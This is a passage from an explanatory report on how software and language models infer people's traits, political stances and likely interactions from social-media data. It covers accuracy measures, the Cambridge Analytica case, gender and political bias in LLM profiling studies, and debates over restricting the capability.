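# Bias and misuse risks in predicting individuals' opinions and interactions from social-media data

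## How opinions and interactions are predicted from social-media data

Social-media platforms record what each person writes, follows, likes and shares. Software can use that record to estimate things the person never stated, such as their age, politics or view of a new law, and what they will do next on the platform. Psychologists were publishing such estimates from Facebook data by 2013, and at least one political consultancy was buying them a year later. Much of the newer research uses large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to continue text or respond to it.

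A method can describe a group quite well and still be wrong about many of the people in it. How wrong it is depends on the data, the method and what the researchers counted as the right answer.

### The data and the three tasks

Joan, an invented user, is a nurse who rents a flat in a city that will soon vote on rent control. Her account has 400 posts, a one-line profile about night shifts and running, 150 likes, 200 follows and many replies to other people. She has never given her age or said how she will vote.

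Attribute inference means using other data about a person to work out a trait they have not stated, such as guessing that a user is in her thirties. Stance detection means guessing whether a person is for or against a given target, such as whether the user favours rent control. Guessing whether she will share a friend's post about rents, or what she would write underneath it, is interaction prediction.

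Most stance research labels single posts, while user-level prediction labels a person, using many of their posts or actions. In *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the two differ in more than scale, because a post is a public statement, whereas a user-level label is closer to a claim about what someone privately thinks. People's public positions and private views do not always match. For example, someone can complain about their landlord every week without wanting the city to cap rents.

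Interaction prediction is also about individuals. *Integrating LLM and Diffusion-Based Agents for Social Simulation* (2025) defines one version of the task as estimating, before anyone has responded to a new item, how likely each user is to engage with it. Forecasting a post's total shares is a different problem, because a forecast of 5,000 can be exactly right without identifying which users will share the post. In *BluePrint* (2025), a dataset for training models to act as social-media users, the model can like, follow, repost, ignore or write a message.

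### One user, four methods

The oldest approach is a classifier, a statistical model fitted to users whose answers the researchers already have. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used Facebook Likes, and their recipe would work on Joan. They made a table with 58,466 users as rows and 55,814 Likes as columns, and entered a 1 wherever a user had liked something and a 0 everywhere else. Nearly all of it was zeros. They therefore compressed it with singular-value decomposition, which replaces the thousands of columns with a few composite ones (here usually 100) that capture which Likes tend to occur together. Each user is then a list of 100 numbers, c₁ to c₁₀₀. For a numeric trait the prediction is a weighted sum:

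age = α + β₁c₁ + … + β₁₀₀c₁₀₀

For a yes-or-no trait, logistic regression turns a similar sum into a probability. To predict Joan's stance on rent control, someone would need to fit the weights on a few thousand users who had said what they thought of it, then apply those weights to Joan's 100 numbers. The result might be a 72% chance that she is in favour, even though nobody has read anything she wrote. Text classifiers work in much the same way, with features such as word sequences in place of Likes.

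A network method also uses data about the people Joan follows. If many of them campaign for rent control, that is evidence of her view even if she never mentions the subject. In *TwiUSD*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind to predict Twitter users' stances on Joe Biden and Donald Trump. An LLM first rates each post by the accounts a user follows for relevance to that user's own content, from 1 (none) to 3 (strong), and the system discards posts rated 1. A graph neural network, a model that updates each point in a network with information from its neighbours, then blends part of the remaining information into the user's own features. Finally, the system classifies the user's stance as favour, against or none.

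Prompting an LLM with Joan's past posts takes less preparation because the model needs no training on labelled users. In *PolitiSky24*, Rostami, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this for users of Bluesky, a Twitter-like network, with Donald Trump and Kamala Harris as the targets. They searched up to 1,000 recent posts per user for the five that most supported the target and the five that most opposed it, and put those ten in the prompt. The LLM returned a label (favour, against or neither), a written reason and three posts as evidence. For Joan, the ten posts would mostly be about her broken heating, and the label would probably be "favour". A reader can check whether the cited posts support the label, but cannot check the weight on c₄₃ in this way.

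The fourth method is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a chosen dataset. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on data from 3,800 users to predict comments. Training gives the model a user's history and a post the user answered, then adjusts the model towards the user's actual reply. The model can also generate a comment that Joan might leave under a landlord association's post, even if she is not one of the 3,800, because her history is included in the prompt. Generated replies were somewhat closer in meaning to the real ones when the model was given the user's history.

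### Where the "true" answers come from

All of these methods need reference labels, if only to measure their accuracy. Suppose Joan intends to vote against rent control because her mother lives on the rent from two rooms, but she has never posted about it. Three annotators read her posts complaining about the heating and label her "favour". An LLM given the same posts also returns "favour", so the researchers score it as correct even though Joan opposes rent control.

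The best way to check a prediction is against the person's own answer to a survey, though people misreport and surveys cost money. Profile self-descriptions are cheaper, but only some people provide them. Kosinski and colleagues took political views from Facebook profiles, so they had them for only 9,752 of their 58,466 volunteers, about one in six. Their result for politics therefore describes people who were willing to state their politics, a group that does not include Joan. For sexual orientation they used the profile field "Interested in", and for ethnicity they judged the profile pictures of 7,000 users themselves.

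Other researchers label users by their behaviour instead of asking them. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) labels Reddit users as Republicans or Democrats according to which of two partisan forums received their comments well. To check these labels, five annotators each read 50 comments per user. They matched the forum-based label 85% of the time on average, and 92% by majority vote. That is good agreement, but neither the forum-based label nor the annotators' judgement is the user's own account of their politics. Hashtags are a much worse substitute for asking. When Niu and colleagues tried two hashtag-based methods on their Twitter users, 56% of users got the opposite stance to the one human annotators had given them.

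In that dataset, 73% of users follow others in the sample, and annotators labelled these users' stances partly by looking at the stances of the accounts they follow. A network method that uses follows will therefore score well partly because the annotators used follows too.

*(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) measured how often annotators misjudge people's opinions from their tweets, using tweets and survey answers from the same 1,129 Americans. Five of the researchers labelled the tweets. Leaving out people with neutral survey answers, about 25% of the users they labelled anti-Trump had given a pro-Trump answer in the survey, and around 30% of those they labelled pro-vaccine or pro-mask had given the opposite answer. The annotators confidently identified almost none of the neutral people. Their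 errors were also in one direction, towards the more liberal position, which is worrying if the labels are used to train a model.

Some of these people had changed their minds between survey and tweet, especially about vaccines. But whatever the gap in time, a person's answers in two survey waves agreed with each other more often than a tweet label agreed with a survey answer, so changes of mind explain only part of the mismatch. The annotators saw only one tweet per person on each topic, and a longer history might have helped. The researchers also deliberately balanced supporters and opponents in the sample. Among all survey respondents, Biden voters outnumbered Trump voters by nearly two to one, so a smaller share of anti-Trump labels would have been wrong in a sample with that ratio.

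PolitiSky24's headline accuracy is 81%. Rostami and colleagues measured it against labels from three experts who had read the posts, not against anything the users reported. They also chose the best of several LLMs on the same 446 users, which tends to inflate the winner's score. The 81% shows that an LLM can do much of an annotator's job, but it doesn't measure how often annotators are right about users' opinions.

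### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the answer key, so 81 matching labels for 100 users is 81%. It is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. In the Facebook study, 4.3% of the men counted as homosexual, so a program that labelled every man heterosexual would have been 95.7% accurate without identifying any gay men. An overall figure can also hide differential accuracy, which means that a model is right more often about one demographic group than another. If a model is right about 90% of men and 70% of women, its overall accuracy on a test with equal numbers of each is 80%.

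Kosinski and colleagues reported a different measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model, given one random person from each of two groups, correctly tells which is which. Random guessing scores 50%. Their abstract gives 85% "of cases" for Democrats and Republicans, which means the model was right about 85 of every 100 such pairs, though it is easy to misread this as 85 of every 100 people. The figure therefore doesn't give the chance that a prediction about a single person, such as Joan, is correct.

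For scores on a scale, researchers usually report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely predicted scores rise and fall with real ones. Squaring r gives the share of the differences between people that the prediction accounts for, so r = 0.40 means 16%. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and status updates alone. They reached r = 0.43, which accounts for about 18% of the differences in income.

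The residual is the prediction error for one person. If a model puts Joan's support for rent control at 70 out of 100 and she reports 40, the residual is 30 points. A false positive is a person wrongly flagged as having a trait. The number of false positives depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait. Suppose 10 users in 1,000 hold a rare opinion, and a tool correctly flags 9 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. About 50 of the roughly 59 people it flags are false positives.

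Hit rate, a lenient measure of interaction prediction, counts a success if the right item appears anywhere in a short list. *Exploring Forum Post Retrieval with Generative Modeling* (2026) reports that its best model put the next post a user engaged with among its top ten guesses 6.7% of the time. That rate can be good enough for a feed, which shows many posts, but as a forecast of what a particular person will do next, the list is usually wrong.

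### From Facebook Likes to Cambridge Analytica

The 2013 study made this kind of prediction famous. Its volunteers had taken psychological tests through a Facebook app called myPersonality, and the typical user had 68 Likes. The model's AUC was 0.95 for distinguishing African Americans from Caucasian Americans, 0.93 for men from women, 0.88 for gay from straight men and 0.75 for lesbian from straight women. It was only 0.60 for predicting whether a user's parents had stayed together until the user was 21. Few of the Likes that helped with prediction were obviously related to the trait. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked anything explicitly gay, and liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence.

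Personality was harder to predict. The best result was a correlation of 0.43, for openness to experience. Kosinski and colleagues called this roughly as informative as the personality test itself, because people who took the test twice got scores that correlated at only 0.50. That comparison reflects the short questionnaire's low reliability as much as the predictive value of Likes. Later work has found similar correlations. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* reports that a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues found correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 between digital traces and the five standard personality traits. Comparisons with human judges sounded far more impressive. According to Stanford's business school, Kosinski and Stillwell needed 10 Likes to judge a person's traits better than a co-worker could, and 70 to do better than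 a close friend.

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy in the British SCL group, wanted to sell such predictions to American campaigns. *Opinion of the Commission* (2019), written by Commissioner Phillips for the US Federal Trade Commission, describes how the data were collected. The Commission took the facts as undisputed because the bankrupt company never answered the complaint. Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge psychologist, ran an app that paid people a few dollars to fill in a survey and share their Facebook data. Participants were told that the app would not download their names or other identifiable information, but it collected their Facebook user IDs. Between 250,000 and 270,000 people in the United States took part. Facebook's rules at the time also let the app collect the profiles and Likes of their friends, another 50 to 65 million people.

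Kogan trained a model on the Likes and survey answers, then used it to score the friends, who had not answered the survey. The company matched the scores to voter records. ICO (2020), the closing letter to Parliament from the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reports that the matched files covered about 30 million Americans and listed each person's name and address with their predicted party, voting frequency and personality.

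Kogan told Parliament that the profiling did not work (*Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan*, 2018). He estimated that the scores were right on all five traits for about 1% of people and wrong on all five for about 6%. If errors on the five traits were independent, both figures imply that the scores were right about any single trait roughly four times in ten. Kogan added that the scores were more accurate than random guessing but less accurate than assuming that everyone is average.

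This is compatible with Likes outperforming a close friend. If the variance of people's real scores is σ², guessing the average for everybody gives a mean squared error of σ². Predictions that have the same average and spread as the real scores, and correlate with them at r, give an error of 2(1 − r)σ², which is larger than σ² whenever r is below 0.5. At r = 0.4, the error is 1.2σ². Pulling every prediction towards the average would reduce it to 0.84σ², which is only modestly better than guessing the average for everybody.

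Unlike Kogan, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had no obvious interest in making the data look harmless. Its investigators, who had seized or reviewed 700 terabytes of material, found that Cambridge Analytica used mostly off-the-shelf software and that some staff doubted the company's public claims. Its marketing claim to have 5,000 data points on each of 230 million adults appeared exaggerated. The models had some success on the people whose data had trained them, but the ICO thought accuracy was "likely much lower" for anyone else, including the app users' friends, who made up nearly all of the 30 million people in the data. The ICO could not determine whether any specific part of a campaign had used Kogan's data.

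Even accurate profiles might not have made ads much more persuasive. Ben Tappin, David Rand and colleagues tested political video ads in survey experiments in 2022. MIT News reported that choosing the ad by one attribute of the viewer, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best ad, but that adding further attributes brought no extra benefit. The advantage varied considerably between the two policies they tested. LLMs have revived the worry about targeted persuasion because they can both infer a reader's personality and write an ad to match it. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, which reports four studies of such ads, warns of a possible "manipulation machine" that needs no human input.

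The episode was still harmful. Tens of millions of people had political and psychological scores attached to their names without having answered any questions, and an inaccurate score is no less intrusive than an accurate one. Kosinski and colleagues had warned in 2013 that such predictions, "even if incorrect", could threaten a person's well-being, freedom or even life.

### Who uses the predictions, and what for

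Platforms have the clearest reason to predict interactions, because the predictions give members a feed that suits them better. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) describes a system that puts a member's profile and past engagement into a prompt and has an LLM turn it into a list of numbers. It does the same for each candidate post, then picks the posts whose numbers are closest to the member's. The system doesn't need to put the member's opinions into words.

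Researchers want to follow public opinion when events move faster than polls can, and to study how rumours spread or how people respond to health measures. Joseph and colleagues think stance detection can supplement surveys but not replace them, partly because people seem to tweet only once their minds are made up. Campaigns defend their use of such data on democratic grounds. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner who investigated Cambridge Analytica, called digital campaigning a positive development because it can reach communities that older methods miss, provided that citizens can trust how parties use their data.

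Matz and colleagues name personalised advertising and salary negotiations as two uses for predicted income. Advertisers could use it to make their ads more relevant. An employer who used it in a negotiation might learn something the applicant had chosen to keep private, or might wrongly believe they had, because at r = 0.43 many of the predictions would be far off.

Investigators in and outside government use attribute inference to help identify unknown people. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, a systematic review from 2018, describes computer forensics as a long-standing user of the technique. For example, if someone is harassing people from an account with a false name, age, gender or writing habits may narrow down who it is. Such a person has a reason to mislead the software, which the review notes makes accurate inference much harder.

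Some proposed uses are protective. In *EVOLVE-X*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2025) forecast how a user's activity and connections will change, and suggest that the forecasts could be used to warn people early about bad outcomes and to recommend friends. They measured how well the models predict the next stage of a user's activity; testing the warnings would require a separate study.

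## Gender and age bias in two tests of language models

Two studies tested whether off-the-shelf LLMs were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. In one, the models read 200 Facebook posts per person and scored the writer's personality. In the other, they had only a username on X (formerly Twitter) and web access. Both papers report bias, but some of the findings rest on a few dozen accounts, and the best-supported finding is easy to misread.

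### Personality scores from Facebook posts

In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) studied 1,000 volunteers from myPersonality, the app that also supplied Kosinski and colleagues' data. They drew the sample at random from adults who had completed a 100-question personality test and written at least 200 status updates. About 63% were women, and the average age was 24. The test measures the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, a tendency to worry and feel low).

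Peters and Matz gave each person's latest 200 updates, in batches of 20, to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT. They prompted the models to score each trait from 1 to 5, without providing examples of users who had already been scored. An update averaged 17 words, so a batch was about 340 words long. They ran the whole process three times, averaging the scores across the ten batches and then across the three runs.

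Across both models and all five traits, the models' scores correlated with the users' own test results at 0.29 on average, which accounts for about 8% of the differences between people. The correlations ranged from 0.22, for GPT-3.5 on conscientiousness, to 0.33, for GPT-4 on openness. GPT-4 did slightly better on every trait, but none of the differences were statistically significant. Peters and Matz cite an average of 0.37 for an earlier model trained on Facebook users with known scores. For 68 of the users, they also had ratings by Facebook friends, who filled in a ten-question form. Those ratings correlated with the users' own scores at 0.30, so on that small sample an LLM was about as accurate as a friend.

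Many of the scores were too high or too low overall, which a correlation doesn't show. Both models rated people as less conscientious, less agreeable and more neurotic than those people rated themselves. GPT-4 also overestimated their extraversion, while GPT-3.5 underestimated it.

The gender differences in the models' scores also didn't match those on the questionnaire. On the questionnaire, women scored higher than men in agreeableness and neuroticism, with no significant gap on the other three traits. Both models scored women higher in agreeableness, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion. The gap in agreeableness was about 0.9 standard deviations in either model's scores, compared with about 0.15 on the questionnaire, as estimated from the test statistics that Peters and Matz report. Neither model's scores showed women's higher neuroticism, which was the only sizeable gender difference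 on the questionnaire.

Peters and Matz then compared the size of men's and women's residuals, ignoring whether each prediction was too high or too low. With both models, the residuals were larger for men on conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. They concluded that the inferences were less accurate for men. For GPT-4, the results line up like this:

| Trait | Women higher on the questionnaire? | Women higher in GPT-4's scores? | GPT-4's error for people in general | Larger residuals |
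|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | No significant gap | Yes | No clear error | No significant difference |
| Conscientiousness | No significant gap | Yes | Too low | Men |
| Extraversion | No significant gap | Yes | Too high | Women |
| Agreeableness | Yes, slightly | Yes, strongly | Too low | Men |
| Neuroticism | Yes | No significant gap | Too high | Men |

### Larger errors, equal correlations

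When Peters and Matz calculated the correlations separately for men and women, they found no significant difference. This is compatible with the residuals because correlations and residuals reflect different kinds of error.

Suppose a hospital shortlists applicants who score at least 3.5 for conscientiousness, and an LLM estimates their scores from their posts. The LLM ranks people perfectly, but it scores everyone 0.4 too low and then adds 0.3 for women. Joan, the nurse from the earlier examples, applies along with five other invented people.

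| Applicant | Questionnaire | LLM's score | Residual | Shortlisted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 3.8 | 3.7 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Priya | 3.4 | 3.3 | 0.1 | No |
| Ruth | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 | No |
| Mark | 3.8 | 3.4 | 0.4 | No |
| Omar | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.4 | No |
| Tom | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 | No |

A correlation depends on how far each score lies from the average of the group. Adding 0.3 to every woman's score raises the women's average by 0.3 too, so those distances stay the same:

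r(x + c, y) = r(x, y)

The correlation is therefore 1 within each gender. But Joan is shortlisted and Mark is not, although their questionnaire scores are identical, and the men's residuals are four times the women's. Anyone who checked only these correlations would have judged the system fair.

The same arithmetic can explain most of what Peters and Matz found, though they do not make this argument. GPT-4 scored everyone too low on conscientiousness and agreeableness, so giving women higher scores brought theirs closer to the truth. It scored everyone too high on extraversion, so giving women higher scores there moved theirs further from the truth, and extraversion was the only trait on which women had the larger residuals. On neuroticism, the models' scores were too high in general and did not reflect women's higher actual level, so the excess was greater for men. GPT-3.5 scored openness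 too low but gave women higher scores than men, and men again had the larger residuals.

So an LLM can be less accurate for men even if men are no harder to read, and the difference in accuracy doesn't show which group the scores favour. If the hospital noticed that the scores were too low and added 0.4 to all of them, the men's scores would be exactly right and the women's would be 0.3 too high. The scores would then be less accurate for women but would favour them just as much as before, with Joan and Priya on the shortlist and Mark the only man.

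With about 630 women and 370 men, the study could easily have missed a difference in correlation smaller than about 0.12, so the correlations for women and men can only be called approximately equal. The benchmark is also self-reported. If men and women use the questionnaire differently, for example by comparing themselves with others of their own gender, some of the gap may come from the questionnaire.

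The evidence on age is much more limited. Peters and Matz split the sample at the median age. GPT-3.5's residuals were larger for the older half on openness and conscientiousness, and smaller on agreeableness. GPT-4's residuals did not differ significantly between the halves. Peters and Matz write in their abstract that predictions were more accurate for younger people on several traits, but this is true only of GPT-3.5. The average user was 24, so the older half probably included many people in their twenties, and the study provides little evidence about pensioners.

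### Demographics from a username

In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) had the models find the posts themselves. They gave each model an X username and asked for the user's age band, gender, socioeconomic status and political orientation. The main models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, and Llama-3-8B-Web, a small open model that can browse.

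The team first set up 48 accounts, one for each combination of four age bands, two genders, two political orientations and three levels of socioeconomic status. GPT-4o wrote 30 posts for each account to fit its assigned identity, and research assistants published them over 15 days. The accounts stayed private until shortly before the test. X suspended 21 of them, mostly after they became public, which left 27. The suspended accounts included all 16 without a written bio, so the team could not test whether a bio makes a difference.

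This design is circular, because a model that identifies the invented people correctly has recognised a language model's idea of them. The researchers told GPT-4o to make the posts reflect the person's gender, age, politics and class, so it produced conservatives who post about church, the flag and country music, and a young liberal man in his "soft guy era". GPT-4o and o3 were both right about gender for 93% of these test accounts, compared with 78% and 79% of real people, respectively.

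The real people were 1,384 X users from a 2018 survey, most of them outside the United States, who had reported their own demographics. The survey had 1,901 users, but the others no longer had an active account under the same name. o3 chose the correct age band for 90% of the remaining users, but one of the four bands ran from 25 to 64 and the median age in the original survey was 33, so answering "25 to 64" every time would probably have done quite well. Political orientation was the hardest to predict, with GPT-4o correct for 59% of users and o3 for 42%.

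Alizadeh and colleagues saw several differences between groups among the 27 test accounts, but none was statistically significant. The two OpenAI models were less accurate about women's age and socioeconomic status than about men's. GPT-4o was less accurate about the politics of conservatives than of liberals, while o3 was less accurate about liberals. Llama never labelled any account female and never identified a conservative, which is consistent with answering "male" and "liberal" every time.

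Most of these gaps also disappeared in the survey sample. GPT-4o identified men's politics slightly better than women's, but the difference was not significant. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the models may be biased against accounts with little activity, since the test accounts, unlike the real ones, were new and sparse. That is possible, but chance is a simpler explanation. With 27 accounts, a handful of different answers would be enough to create or reverse a gap, and the two OpenAI models did worse on opposite political sides.

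Two differences did hold up among the 1,384 real users. The o3 model identified men's gender more reliably than women's, and GPT-4o was significantly less accurate about the politics of conservatives than of liberals or moderates. The researchers merged the middle three of the survey's five political categories, so people who called themselves somewhat conservative counted as moderates, and "conservatives" here means only those who called themselves strongly conservative.

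When the question is whether someone is conservative, accuracy among conservatives is the share of them that the model identifies. A model that seldom answers "conservative" will score badly on this measure, but it will also seldom mislabel others as conservative. The people it overlooks lose out when a campaign is looking for supporters but benefit when a government is looking for opponents.

### Prompts with no room for "unknown"

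Alizadeh and colleagues were most struck by the result for suspended accounts. Only the name and profile picture were still visible, but every model still gave answers. Accuracy for gender and politics did not differ significantly from that for accounts that still had their posts.

The prompts are partly to blame. Alizadeh and colleagues tried three wordings, all of which listed the permitted answers (female or male, for gender) without an "unknown" option. Two also told the model to add nothing else. A model that labels a suspended account "female" is therefore following instructions, and the experiment can't show whether it would have guessed if allowed to decline. But an operator who uses such a prompt on 10,000 usernames will get 10,000 answers, and those based on a first name will look the same as those based on years of posts.

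A model can answer demographic questions without a real basis for its answers. Mistral, another model in the study, answered them readily, but when the researchers asked it to explain one of its choices, it replied that it could not access individual Twitter accounts.

Other researchers have measured how much models guess when there is nothing to go on. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, took 212 questions that contain no information about the person asking, such as what to know before going on a cruise. They asked 18 models to infer that person's gender, race, class, education and location. The measure was simple:

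response rate = questions with a definite answer ÷ all questions

The ideal score is zero, but GPT-4.1 mini, Grok-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored close to 100%, whereas GPT-5 almost always declined to guess. GPT-4.1 mini attributed 157 of the questions to men and 53 to women. When Panda and colleagues changed the prompt to encourage models to abstain, the guesses about gender and race almost disappeared, although some models still inferred that the person was well educated.

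The wording of the prompt therefore matters a great deal. *Polarization by Default* (2026), an audit of how LLMs select content for users, also relies on inferred demographics. Its prompt offers "unknown" for gender, politics and minority status, and adds "Do not guess." This lets researchers see which answers are missing, but users who reveal little about themselves will tend to drop out of the results, and they may differ from those who reveal a lot.

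### Where the bias comes from

Peters and Matz say they do not know why the gender gaps arose. They suggest that the gaps may come from something in the models' training or from real differences in how people express themselves online. Together, the two studies and later work support a somewhat more definite answer, at least for gender.

A model trained on little writing by some group might judge its members less accurately. Its errors should then be noisier, and the correlation within that group should be lower. Peters and Matz did not find this for men, and the age differences they found with GPT-3.5 disappeared with GPT-4. A lack of training data could explain GPT-4o's trouble with strong conservatives, but models are not always less accurate for the right. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five LLMs on predicting votes in the European Parliament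 and found them more accurate for far-right groups than for far-left ones, though predicting a politician's vote is a different task from reading a stranger's account.

Under-representation is a more obvious danger for classifiers that researchers train themselves. A classifier trained on the 1,000 myPersonality users would learn mostly from women and from people in their twenties, with very few older men in its training data.

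There is plenty of evidence that LLMs pick up gender stereotypes from their training text. When the models in the study by Panda and colleagues attributed a neutral question to a woman, they often cited her supposed empathy or love of planning. They tended to attribute technical questions to men, often without giving a reason. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026), 16 recent models associated physical descriptions with one gender or the other, and their associations only partly matched those of human raters.

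*The Personality Trap* (2026) describes an experiment in which models received answers to a personality test and invented a person to match. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 invented more women, two Llama models invented more men, and 29% of the people GPT-4o invented were non-binary. So models connect personality with gender, but not all in the same direction, which makes it risky to generalise from one model to another.

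Stereotypes would explain why women received such high scores for agreeableness in the Facebook study, but they explain the neuroticism scores much less well. Women have long been stereotyped as more anxious and emotional, and women in this sample did report more neuroticism, yet neither model scored them significantly higher than men. If the models were simply applying stereotypes to anyone who sounded female, neuroticism is one of the first traits on which women should have scored higher.

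**How people write.** Men and women may give a model different text to work with. In *Women are Warmer but No Less Assertive than Men*, Park, Yaden and colleagues (2016) studied this using posts by 68,228 users of myPersonality, which was also Peters and Matz's source. They sorted the words into 1,281 topics and compared how much men and women used each. Most differences were small, and only five topics differed by at least half a standard deviation. Women wrote more about family, friends and being excited, and men more about politics, sport and winning. Overall, women's language was warmer and very slightly more assertive.

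A model could therefore score women as more agreeable without identifying which writers were women. The topic containing "family", "friends", "wonderful" and "blessed" had the highest score for warmth, which Park and colleagues calculated from the personality scores of the people who used each topic. That score was only 0.16 on a scale similar to a correlation. The gender difference in using the topic was half a standard deviation, or roughly 0.24 on the same scale, so the words are a better clue to a writer's gender than to their warmth. If a model treats the words as strong evidence of agreeableness, it will overestimate how much more agreeable women are than men, as both GPT models did.

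This seems the most likely explanation for the gap in agreeableness. It does not support the suggestion by Peters and Matz that women may reveal more accurate information about their personalities online, because then the correlations should have been higher among women. It also does not completely rule out stereotypes, since posts often reveal the writer's gender ("my husband made dinner"). To separate the two explanations, someone would have to change only those clues and see whether the scores changed.

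Writing style can also affect the quality of a model's answers, not just the personality scores it assigns, even when nobody mentions gender. For *It's How You Ask* (2026), researchers rewrote real workplace requests to chatbots with features that are more common in women's writing. The models' replies became shorter, simpler and less formal, and imitation of the user's style could not fully explain the change.

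Bias can also come from the labels that researchers treat as correct. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) describes a gender classifier for Reddit whose labels came from tags that users had attached to their own names, so they cover only people who chose to display one of two genders. The partisan forums used as labels in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* similarly over-represent people who like to argue about politics. A classifier trained on such labels may be less accurate for everyone else.

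This can't explain how the GPT models behaved in the two main studies, because the researchers did not train them on any labels. But labels did affect the results. A model that can answer only "female" or "male" is wrong about every non-binary user. And if Alizadeh and colleagues had counted "somewhat conservative" users as conservatives, GPT-4o's accuracy for conservatives could have been quite different.

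Alizadeh and colleagues infer from the suspended accounts that the models rely mainly on names to determine gender. This is plausible, since the OpenAI models scored far above chance on gender. All three models were also more accurate about gender when an account had a profile picture. The researchers extend the concern to politics, where it has less support. GPT-4o and o3 chose correctly between two political options for 48% and 52% of the test accounts. If a model does no better than chance when it can see the posts, similar accuracy without them is not evidence of which clues it uses.

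Names are still a poor basis for a label. They will be least reliable for people whose names are unisex or rare in the model's training data, though this sample was too small to show it. The risk of mislabeling is greatest for people who post very little, because their accounts contain little else to correct a wrong guess based on the name.

### Newer models

Both studies tested old models. Peters and Matz used versions from March 2023, and the other study used GPT-4o and o3, which newer models have long since surpassed. Nobody appears to have repeated either study's comparison of groups with a model from 2026, so it is unclear whether current models have the same gender and political gaps, though there is some evidence on related questions.

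Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, ran a similar test of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 1,214 Italian Facebook users. As with GPT-4, the scores were too low for agreeableness and conscientiousness and too high for extraversion. These overall errors matter for bias because, when a model gives one gender higher scores, they determine which gender's scores are more accurate. However, Marengo and colleagues adjusted their correlations for sex and age and did not compare men's errors with women's.

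They also found that the two models' scores correlated much more strongly with each other than with the users' own answers. After they combined the two years of posts, the correlations between the models were between 0.58 and 0.83, depending on the trait. The correlations with the users' answers were between 0.13 and 0.23, or up to 0.31 after a correction for the unreliability of the very short questionnaire. So a second opinion from a different company's model would be of limited use, because both models may well make the same mistake.

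Harbison and Goel (2026), in *LEX-EC*, tested five models, including the more recent GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave each model one Facebook status from each of 164 myPersonality users and asked whether the writer was high or low on each trait. Of 50 correlations, four were statistically significant, and two or three would be expected by chance. On student essays of about 670 words, GPT-5.4-mini's correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.22. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Peters and Matz, who had far more text per person and used full scores instead of high-or-low labels. But the newer models weren't consistently better than the older ones, which suggests that performance is limited partly by how little a short text reveals. Both newer models were small, and the study doesn't break down its results by gender.

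Harbison and Goel also asked GPT-4o-mini to explain its judgements of extraversion from students' introductions to their classmates. Half of the explanations cited the student's demographics or the subject of the post. When they told the model to concentrate on language and style, 32% still did. References to sport and fitness did not help identify extraverts, since they appeared in 14 explanations that correctly called someone extraverted and in 14 that did so incorrectly. Such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but they would sound convincing to somebody reading a report on a job applicant.

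### Whether to restrict the capability

Alizadeh and colleagues recommend that AI companies restrict this kind of profiling in products for the public, while keeping controlled access for verified researchers. They worry mainly that profiling is now cheap enough for anyone with a list of usernames, including advertisers and state-backed influence campaigns, to sort people by age, class and politics. None of the models they tested refused. They want researchers to keep access because platforms have closed their data feeds or charge high prices for them, which has made it hard to study public opinion or misinformation. Peters and Matz likewise suggest that models may need guardrails to stop people from obtaining psychological profiles of thousands or millions of users.

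A restriction on browsing would make mass profiling less convenient, but would not end it. Peters and Matz pasted in the posts, so they didn't need a model that could browse, and anyone who has already collected posts can do the same. An open model can also run on its user's own computer, where no company can refuse the request. Llama-3-8B-Web was bad at the task, but it was a small model even in 2025.

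Verifying researchers would not make the predictions less biased either. An approved project that forces a model to choose between "female" and "male" will get the same guesses from names as anyone else. GPT-5's behaviour is more encouraging here than the proposal to restrict access, since it declined almost every time Panda and colleagues asked it to guess who was behind a neutral question. They attribute such caution more to training choices than to a model's size, which would put it within a company's control. But their questions contained no evidence about the person, and a real profile nearly always contains some. It would be useful to know what GPT-5 does with a suspended account that still shows a first name and a photograph.

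## Inferring political views from non-political posts, likes and follows

When given only a real person's X username, GPT-4o and o3 got politics wrong more often than any other trait. LLMs can do better when the prompt includes plenty of the person's writing, even if most of it is about religion, cars or television. Likes, follows and friends' posts also carry information about a person's views. Published accuracies for this task range from little better than a coin toss to 97%, and much of that variation comes from which people were tested.

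### Guessing a party from general conversation

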